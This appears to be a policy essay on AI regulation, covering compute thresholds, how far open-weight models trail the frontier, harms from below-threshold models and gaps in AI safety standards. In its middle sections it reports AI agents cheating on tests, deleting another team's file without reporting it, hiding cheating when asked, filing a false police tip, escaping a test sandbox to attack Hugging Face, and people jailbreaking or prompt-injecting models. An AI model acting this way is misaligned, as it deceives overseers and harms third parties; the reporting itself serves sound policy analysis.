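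A lower line means more tests, which is affordable only if a cheap screening test can clear most models first.

Many existing laws and proposals combine their criteria in a less helpful way. California's full duties, for example, depend on both compute and revenue. Joining two conditions with "and" removes false alarms, but it misses every model that either condition alone would miss. Fewer models are missed if the conditions are joined with "or", though there are more false alarms. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both options. If the aim is to have only safe models below the line, "or" is the better choice, at least for deciding which models to test.

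The EU comes closest to this, through the Commission's power to designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, doubts that this power will help much in practice. Officials cannot examine every general-purpose model, so he expects them to choose which ones to examine based on the compute figure or a general sense of which companies matter. Both methods will work less well as more companies find ways to build capable models without enormous training runs. A required screening test would at least give officials some results to act on.

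Bommasani and colleagues warn, based on experience with an earlier AI rule in New York, that many companies may conclude that a law doesn't apply to them if they alone make that judgment. A compute threshold has an advantage here over a secret test score because an outsider can confirm the amount of compute.

### Who should move the line, and how often

If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls tenfold a year, a compute threshold that officials update once a year will be ten times too high just before each update. With quarterly updates, it will never be more than about 1.8 times too high. Company thresholds need much less updating, while capability tests need new tasks whenever models master the old ones.

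Officials also have to know whether to raise or lower a compute threshold, which depends on its purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A threshold meant to identify frontier models should therefore rise from 10²⁵ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over two years. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability should fall over the same period, to 10²³ FLOP on Ho's best guess. The two would then be 2,500 times apart, so one threshold could not serve both purposes. The falling threshold is the relevant one for deciding which models can safely have lighter duties, unless society's defences have improved enough to make that fixed level of capability less dangerous.

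The EU faces this choice now. Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without a new law. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. But in April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. He dated the threshold to 2023 and said that tens of models would probably exceed it within months.

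So many new entrants will create pressure to raise the threshold, which makes sense if the aim is to supervise only the frontier. But raising it would also move more capable models into the lower tier, where the EU does not require developers to test for dangerous abilities. The criteria that the Commission has put off may matter more than the threshold's value. Epoch AI argues that periodic updates to the threshold would be enough if the only change were better methods in the main stage of training. They are probably not enough when capability comes increasingly from distillation, reasoning and tools. Bommasani and colleagues likewise want officials to be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold.

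American states are in a weaker position, because California's officials can only recommend changes to the legislature. By Ho's best guess, a year's delay in passing a bill would multiply the error by another factor of ten. An expert agency required to revise the threshold on a fixed schedule would do better, provided it could lower the threshold as well as raise it. Barnett describes a more drastic alternative, in which governments keep the threshold accurate for longer by restricting research that makes training more efficient. He proposes this as part of an international regime for restraining AI development, and it would be far out of proportion as a way to keep a tier boundary up to date.

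Frequent revision makes it harder for developers to plan. The agency could announce each new threshold three months ahead and apply it only to training runs that start after the notice period. The 70-billion-parameter model takes about seven weeks to train on 10,000 chips, so its developer would know the tier before starting and could finish under the same rules. On Ho's best guess, three months' notice would leave the threshold less than twice as high as it should be, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty about where to set it.

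## How much harm models below the threshold can do

Sorting mistakes matter only if models below the line can do serious harm. Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models and cheap models, which are not necessarily below any legal threshold. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, takes at least 217 gigabytes to run, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The 70-billion-parameter model would fit in about 35 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte per parameter. GLM-5.3's training compute is unknown, so the model could be above or below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Price doesn't reliably show which side a model is on either, because it depends more on the cost of running the model than on the cost of training it.

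### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

To measure the lag, researchers take an open-weight model's score and look up when a closed model first matched it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Because the lag grows between releases, Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights.

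| Open-weight model | Lag at release | EU threshold (10²⁵ FLOP) | US state thresholds (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | Above, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | Below, at about 4 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | Compute unknown | Compute unknown |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Compute unknown | Compute unknown |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | Compute unknown | Probably below |

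The Llama figure comes from Meta, and the R1 figure is Epoch AI's estimate. Raschka lists Ergo as having 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. Using the 6ND formula with those 55 billion, Ergo's training compute would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after about 30 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ FLOP only after 300 trillion, which is far more text than developers normally use. So a model can be four to six months behind the frontier and still fall below a legal threshold.

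Other methods give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and the length they can manage doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore

log₂ 1.74 × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, but a similar extrapolation has already failed. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in another Artificial Analysis index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. He doubted this result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the lag was still 93 days by Raschka's measure.

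Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests, where GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model. All of these figures count only closed models that the public can use. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the true lag longer.

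There is less evidence on small models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models from less than a year earlier. But this estimate limits only the hardware needed to run a model, and a developer can use a great deal of compute to train a small one.

### When a restricted ability reaches other models

If the lag stays at about six months, restricting an ability at the frontier delays its spread by about six months. In April 2026, Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Within five months, Zhipu had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could do the same, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the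 time with simple techniques, all of which failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in making GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Zhipu itself held back the weights for two weeks after announcing the model on 14 August, explaining that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. By Zhipu's own figures, which KIberblick reproduces, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8. It was behind Fable 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, although its score on one such test was 54.4, up from 24.4 for the previous version.

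Open-weight models will probably catch up again. By 1 December 2026, two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The exercise contained no deliberately planted flaw. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, one could solve it by June or July 2027.

Capabilities may take longer to reach models below a compute threshold. The training compute of the two models is unknown, but if each took between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, Ho's best guess implies that about as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter model used would be enough to match them after 14 to 26 months. Distillation could shorten this time.

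A delay is valuable if defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations Anthropic gave access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. A law that exempts below-threshold models because they are behind the frontier therefore depends on defenders doing this work during each delay.

### Specialised biological models

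Some biological models do things that chatbots do badly, even though they need less compute than frontier models. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. EvolutionaryScale's protein model, ESM3, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The Arc Institute's Evo 2, which generates DNA, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula. That is 22% of the EU's upper threshold and 2% of the American ones.

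Evo 2 probably has no duties under the EU's model rules, because DNA sequences are not among the outputs the Commission looks for in a general-purpose model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which both models would have crossed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the state frontier laws contain no similar threshold.

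In 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the designs produced working viruses. The virus is harmless to people, the scientists were experts with a laboratory, and Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. The experiment is good evidence that such models can design working viral genomes, but weak evidence that they could help an amateur make a weapon, because growing and testing a pathogen remains difficult.

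The usual safety tests are not much help with DNA models, because they measure whether a chatbot will help with harmful requests. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, measures how often attackers can get a general-purpose model to help with biological weapons. Attackers succeed in 2.9% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of attempts against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A DNA model does not hold conversations or refuse requests, so a regulator would have to test what it can design.

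### What attackers have done with cheap models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers take software that security professionals wrote to test clients' defences and connect it to "cheap, capable open models", or to models they access through illegal resellers. The most popular of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

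The NCSC reported that attackers exploited no new weaknesses, that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would have lacked, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks are also noisy and easy to detect, for now. This fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast that AI would mostly improve existing methods up to 2027 instead of creating new ones.

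Attacks can become more common without any new technique. Suppose a criminal has a 1% chance of extorting $100,000 from a company with an ordinary attack. The attempt brings in $1,000 on average, so it loses money if it takes $2,000 of a skilled person's time. If an AI agent does the same work for $200, the criminal makes an average of $800 per company attacked.

The NCSC's account supports the claim that cheap models are good enough for ordinary crime. But it does not show how many of the attacks involved a model below a particular threshold, because the NCSC did not name the models attackers used, and the illegal resellers probably sell access to closed models as well as open ones.

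Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a better-documented case, in which a young man in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was not very skilled, and investigators found his CV on a server he was using for the attacks. He gave the models vague instructions and they worked out the details. Uren thinks he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a personal computer, but this is an informed opinion, not a test result. The training compute of all three models is unknown.

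The evidence is firmer for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026. Uren cites an independent evaluation that found it competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, though worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. Moonshot's published figures, 32 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion training tokens, imply about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. That is below the EU's upper threshold and slightly less than the 70-billion-parameter model used. A developer with the same compute and equally good methods could presumably build a similar model.

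Nobody has a complete record of misuse. The law firm Mishcon points out that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models to avoid monitoring. The lack of reported cases involving small downloaded models is therefore only weak evidence that they are safe.

### Whether less capable models behave worse

A model can also cause harm without anyone intending it. In December 2026 Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work, using 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

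| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

How often a model cheats may depend more on its developer's training methods than on its ability. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, and OpenAI's cheaper model cheated about as rarely as its best one. Grok 4.7, a closed model, cheated more often than all four open-weight models. Some results do suggest that weaker models cheat more, since the open-weight models cheated much more often than the leaders and Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's cheaper line.

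We can't tell from these results whether below-threshold models are less reliable. Most developers do not publish their training compute, so nobody can sort the 20 models into legal tiers. The margins of error are also wide enough to make small differences meaningless, though not the difference between 4% and 40%. Opus 5.5's true rate, for example, could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. A proper test would compare models of several sizes that one developer trained in the same way. Comparing Astra and Sol is a rough version of this test, and the tracker found almost no difference between them.

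The ranking also changes with the kind of misbehaviour. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in web pages or documents. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose tier is also unclear, followed such instructions 94.3% of the time in a version of the test that allows 15 attempts.

Other tests found cheating at every level of ability. The UK's AI Security Institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five frontier models, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when asked. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 also cheated and broke instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

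In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in October. The tip was marked as spam. Haiku 4.5's training compute is unknown, and one incident cannot show whether small models do this more often than large ones. But it does show that a model without frontier abilities can waste the time of people who never agreed to use it.

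The damage misbehaviour causes also depends on the model's capabilities. That same month, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test. A weaker model might have tried to cheat more often without managing to escape.

### How much risk one more model adds

A below-threshold model may be able to do harm but add little risk, because much of the harm would have happened without it. The hacker in Addis Ababa used closed models with serious safeguards from two companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got around the flags by rewording the requests and insisting that he had permission. If a criminal can already do this, he gains little from a weaker model with no safeguards.

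Defenders can use AI too, and often have better models than attackers. Even GLM-5.3 is useful for defence. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Zhipu says the model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Uren concludes that governments should concentrate on securing computer systems, because keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

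He is probably right that better security would prevent more ordinary hacking than any check on models. But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix. Open-source projects often publish a repair in their code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the repair to work out what was wrong, so the faster defenders publish repairs, the more material attackers have. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could use such repairs to produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 per attack.

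The NCSC also doubts that a stronger model is enough to give defenders the advantage. Its *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes the target's system, while a hospital cannot let an agent experiment on its own network. David Chismon, a technical chief at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. So far the evidence is mixed. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November officials had seen a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities but not yet a matching rise in exploitation. The attacks that did increase used old weaknesses.

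Another problem with the added-risk argument is deciding what to compare a model with. If ten equally capable models are already available, an eleventh adds almost no risk. The same was true of the tenth and perhaps the fifth, yet together they may add a great deal. A regulator who judged each model against those already released would approve every one after the first. It makes more sense to ask what a rule covering all new models would prevent. Such a rule would do very little about abilities that are already widespread, since nobody can recall copies of models already released. It could still make a difference for an ability that no open-weight model has yet, provided it applied to the first developer to publish a model with that ability.

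### Common harm and catastrophe

The evidence is fairly clear that models below the EU's threshold, and certainly those below the American ones, can do common kinds of harm by helping with fraud and routine hacking and by making mistakes that hurt the people who rely on them. The harm in each case is usually limited, but a great many people can be affected. Testing the 70-billion-parameter model before release would prevent only some of this harm, because many substitutes exist and most of the remedies, such as installing updates and checking an agent's work, are up to computer and AI users.

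Catastrophic harm is different because a single successful attempt is enough to cause it. There is no well-documented case of a below-threshold model causing harm on the scale that California's law defines as catastrophic. But the models now below the thresholds are recent, and their successors will probably be able to do what today's frontier models can do. The argument that substitutes exist is also weaker here, since few or no freely available models may yet have the abilities needed to cause such harm.

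As a rough comparison, a $1 million check on the 70-billion-parameter model would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so neither side can prove its case this way. But an evaluator can test whether a model has the few capabilities that would make such a disaster possible. A hacking model like GLM-5.3 or a model that designs viruses is much more likely to have them than an ordinary chatbot with the same training compute.

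## Whether existing standards cover the hazards

Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model sells it as a software agent. A customer gives the agent access to its code and describes a bug. The agent finds the cause, writes a fix, runs it and installs any other software it needs. The agent could cause harm by giving unsafe advice, writing insecure code, helping a customer attack someone else's computers, or taking actions that nobody authorised. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, other people could remove its safeguards.

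Few standards for these hazards bind the developer. A coding agent is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, and the model is below the thresholds for frontier duties. The developer might still adopt a standard because customers want a certificate or because a court might treat it as a measure of reasonable care. Before making these standards compulsory, a lawmaker needs to know what they would add.

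### A well-run firm and a safe product

The best-known standard the developer could adopt is ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from 2023 and covers how an organisation manages AI. The developer must write an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess its systems' risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as testing a system against its requirements and logging what the system does. The developer decides which controls it needs and justifies leaving out the rest. To get a certificate, it shows an outside auditor its policies, risk assessments and records, and the auditor checks that staff follow the documented practices.

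In *EN 18286*, a presentation for the certification company BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) sum up ISO/IEC 42001 with the question "Does this organization govern its development and use of AI responsibly?" They find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that matches the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act also requires companies to monitor each high-risk system after selling it, while ISO/IEC 42001 provides only for a review of the organisation's performance.

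A performance standard, by contrast, sets a result that the product must reach, regardless of how well the company is organised. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

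A firm can therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its product fails a performance test. Suppose the agent sometimes runs commands outside the folder a customer assigned to it. The developer decides to tolerate this in up to 5% of runs, finds 40 violations in 1,000 test runs, records the result and has a manager approve the release. (A rate of 4% is plausible, since many models cheated more often than that in Gray Swan's tests.) An auditor would find a limit, a test, a record and a responsible manager, and could properly issue the certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 allows the firm to choose a lenient limit. But the agent would fail a performance standard that allowed only one violation in 1,000 runs.

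Performance standards have a weakness too, because someone has to show that the product meets the limit. To be 95% confident that the agent breaks the rule in no more than one run in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 runs without a violation, because an agent with exactly that violation rate would have about a 5% chance of producing none (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That is practical for a software agent. Proving a rate of one failure in a billion flight-hours the same way would take about 3 billion flight-hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft, so aircraft makers also rely on analysing the design and controlling how engineers develop it. A numerical limit would work much better for the agent's everyday errors than for a very rare disaster.

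Some product-safety standards combine the two approaches. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, a carmaker rates each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. At the most demanding level these ratings can produce, the standard sets a hardware target of less than one dangerous random fault per 100 million hours. It sets no failure rate for software, which doesn't wear out as hardware does, and instead prescribes design and testing methods. At the same level, for example, it strongly recommends tests showing that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome.

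Such tests reveal little about a neural network, because a dense model like the 70-billion-parameter example runs nearly the same arithmetic for every prompt, and a single question exercises almost all the code. ISO 26262 also concerns malfunctions, but a model that confidently gives bad advice may be working as its developer built it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with systems that cause harm without a fault. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, shows that international specifications on functional safety and AI were still unfinished in July 2026.

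ISO 26262 would nevertheless catch some of the agent's mistakes. If a supplier used the agent to write braking software, the software would still have to meet the standard, and the supplier would have to justify relying on the agent as a tool. This protection applies even if nobody checked the model before release, but it exists only in industries with a demanding product standard.

### Guidance without a pass mark

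ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, give more advice on finding hazards. Neither sets requirements for certification, so a developer can show that it followed them only through its own records, such as a list of risks and what it did about each.

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, a general standard for managing an organisation's risks, to AI. Firms that use it are meant to consider a wide range of people, from customers and suppliers to affected communities and society at large. However, Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. Safety standards define risk as the probability and severity of harm to people. The difference matters because ISO 31000 allows a firm to deal with a risk by transferring it. The developer of an AI agent could buy insurance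 against claims for deleted databases without making the agent any less likely to delete one.

Under the four parts of the NIST framework (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), the firm makes people responsible for AI risk, works out what a system is for and whom it could affect, measures the risks and decides what to do about them. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which lists 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. Some of these actions fit the agent closely, such as attacking the model to see whether it will produce malicious code and checking that fine-tuning has not weakened its safeguards.

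Of the documents meant for developers of any size, this profile probably comes closest to naming the right tests. But developers can choose which actions to take, and NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. A developer could find that its model writes malicious code in response to 30% of requests, record the result, accept the risk and still plausibly claim to have followed the framework. A regulator could make the tests compulsory, but would have to set the pass marks itself.

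### The European standards

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for high-risk AI systems at the European Commission's request. The first to gain legal force is EN 18286, which covers quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission listed it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to show compliance with Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

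EN 18286 goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 because it requires a firm to show how its procedures keep each AI system in line with the Act, from design to retirement. An auditor therefore looks for evidence about each product, including its requirements, test results and technical file. EN 18286 is still a management standard, and Naderi and colleagues stress that it is neither a procedure for assessing a product nor a risk management system.

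The coding agent's developer could apply EN 18286 voluntarily, but would get much less from it. Naderi and colleagues assessed each clause of the standard for companies whose systems are not high-risk. They concluded that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of it, that 37% would need reinterpreting, and that 16% would lose its content because it refers to legal duties these companies don't have. Most of the losses are in the parts that make EN 18286 stricter than ISO/IEC 42001. Of eight clauses that the presentation lists as additions, only the one on verifying and validating each system could still be fully assessed. Four would need reinterpreting, and three, including the one on monitoring after sale, would lose their content. Naderi and colleagues warn that without clear declarations the certified quality "collapses toward an empty statement". BSI sells certification, so it had little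 commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

A draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, deals more directly with hazards. The company must identify the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse. It must then estimate the risks, test the system, reduce the risks, judge those that remain and keep collecting information after release. These steps would all be useful for the coding agent. But according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft requires companies to set criteria for acceptable risk and "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft also covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it counts property damage only when that damage could affect one of these. If the agent wiped a company's sales records without affecting anyone's health, safety or rights, the standard probably wouldn't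 cover the loss.

The draft is also not yet in force. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafting committee finalised a version in December 2025. Consultation began the following May, and the German part ran until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on AI standards that get a positive result in consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will address the comments in the next version, so the first edition may contain problems reviewers have already pointed out. In July, standards on logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and data quality were also unfinished.

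### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's code for general-purpose models has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for developers of all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. A developer that trains a model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore follow every part of the code meant for it without testing whether the model can help with a cyberattack, unless the Commission has designated the model as having systemic risk.

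The safety chapter is more specific than the ISO standards. For each systemic risk, a developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must describe its approach in a safety framework and report to the EU's AI Office on how it applied the framework to each model. The chapter comes closer to a performance standard because a test result can put the model in a higher tier. But the developer decides where each tier begins, so two developers could draw different conclusions from the same score.

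Other parts of the chapter concern how the company is run. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the developer must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about risks. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The study finds that the division of responsibilities needs the most clarification, and it interprets the duties in light of proportionality, a general principle of EU law. Proportionality would matter a great deal if lawmakers extended the chapter to a company with 20 employees, which could hardly have a separate department for each responsibility. A fixed set of tests would be easier for such a company to use.

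### Five hazards and the clauses that address them

The table shows where the coding agent's hazards appear in these documents. The prEN standards are drafts.

| Hazard | Clauses that address it | Gap for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | ISO/IEC 42001: 6.1.4 (effects on people), A.6.2.4 (testing); NIST: Measure 2.5 and 2.6 (reliability and safety); prEN 18228: clause 8 (testing) | No maximum error rate, and no fixed list of subjects to test |
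| Insecure code | NIST: Measure 2.7 (security); Cyber Resilience Act standards, for the finished product | No limit on flaws in the code the agent writes; code for a firm's own use may escape product rules |
| Help with cyberattack | prEN 18228: 6.2.2 (foreseeable misuse); NIST: Measure 2.7; Code of Practice: Measure 4.1 (capability tiers) | The code's measure applies only to models with systemic risk; the others set no limit on capability |
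| Unauthorised actions | ISO/IEC 42001: A.6.2.6 and A.6.2.8 (monitoring and logs); NIST: Manage 2.4 (shutting a system down); prEN 18229 (human oversight) | No limit on how often they happen; the European draft is for high-risk systems |
| Removal of safeguards after release | NIST: Measure 2.7 (effects of fine-tuning); Code of Practice: Measure 5.1 (safeguards that resist attack); EN 18286: 9.4 (monitoring after sale) | NIST is voluntary, the code's measure applies only to models with systemic risk, and nobody can monitor every downloaded copy |

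Existing standards mention each of the five hazards in at least one clause. But none of these clauses sets a numerical requirement for the agent's developer, and the strictest apply mostly to high-risk systems or models with systemic risk.

Insecure code is probably the best-covered hazard, because EU product law applies to much of the software that people buy. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes a November 2026 standard that sets out general security principles for products such as browsers, operating systems and password managers. More than 30 standards are in preparation, and the Act's main duties apply from December 2027. A company that sells a password manager will have to make it secure even if an AI agent wrote most of it. But firms also write a lot of software they never sell, such as scripts for handling customer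 records, and product rules do not cover it.

The gap is more worrying for cyberattacks. Kimi K2.5, which did well on some cybersecurity tasks, was probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the code's safety chapter would not cover it by default. The other clauses leave the developer to decide how much hacking ability is too much.

The missing numerical limits are easier to set for some hazards than for others. For insecure code, experts could give every agent the same 1,000 programming tasks and set a maximum number of serious flaws. For unauthorised actions, they could set a limit like the one in 1,000 used earlier. Nobody knows how much hacking ability in a freely available model would cause an unacceptable amount of crime, so any limit there would be partly a guess. A common limit would still be better than letting each developer choose its own, since developers have a commercial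 reason to choose a lenient one.

### Standards written for narrow AI

Ziosi and colleagues offer an explanation for many of these gaps. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to reducing risks, and found that standards bodies developed most AI-specific risk standards for narrow AI, before general-purpose models became important. They cite ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 as examples. The paper's title refers to frontier AI, but the paper defines the term as systems that can perform a variety of tasks and sets no minimum compute, so the finding applies to the 70-billion-parameter model.

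The international committee on AI had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité. The published standards include methods for treating unwanted bias in classification and regression, which are typical narrow tasks. Guidance on the risks of generative AI was still in preparation, as were a series on testing AI and a standard for reporting incidents.

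Most risk standards start by defining what the system is for. For a program that looks for fractures in X-rays, the purpose also determines the tests, the users and the likely mistakes. But a coding agent's purpose is to write software, which includes programs that scan a network for weaknesses, and a security team and a criminal may make the same request. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. They classify this as a failure to apply what is already known, so better practice could fix part of it without a new standard.

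Standards also require a firm to define its role, which is hard when several firms contribute to one product. One company might train the model, another might add the tools that turn it into an agent, and a customer might leave a password where the agent can find it. If the agent uses the password to open a system it should not access, each could have left that hazard for another to manage. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list these dependencies or divide responsibility for them. They count this among the problems that challenge established risk management itself, so certifying each company would not solve it.

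Choosing a baseline for added risk is also a problem in developers' own assessments, since many compare a new model with their previous one or a competitor's. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth will be about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point (1.1¹⁰), even though every release met the rule. A principle in European transport regulation avoids this by requiring a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

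The paper does not estimate how much harm these gaps cause and deliberately proposes no solutions. ISO/IEC 42001 does not exclude general-purpose models, and a conscientious firm could use it to manage one well. Its weakness is that it leaves the hardest decisions to the firm.

Defenders of existing standards can reply that most AI products are narrow and need nothing more. This is true of a product that does one task, has known users, makes errors that someone can count, and produces output that is of little use for anything harmful. The fracture program qualifies, particularly since medical device law also applies to it. So does a system that predicts pump failures. A new check designed for general-purpose models would make such products more expensive and very little safer.

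The reply can hold even for a product built on the 70-billion-parameter model. If a company uses the model to sort incoming emails into five categories, and the software accepts no other output, a user cannot make it write malicious code. But users may be able to talk a customer-service assistant with an open text box into other tasks. And if the developer has published the weights, a regulator cannot infer from a safe email sorter what other people do with the model.

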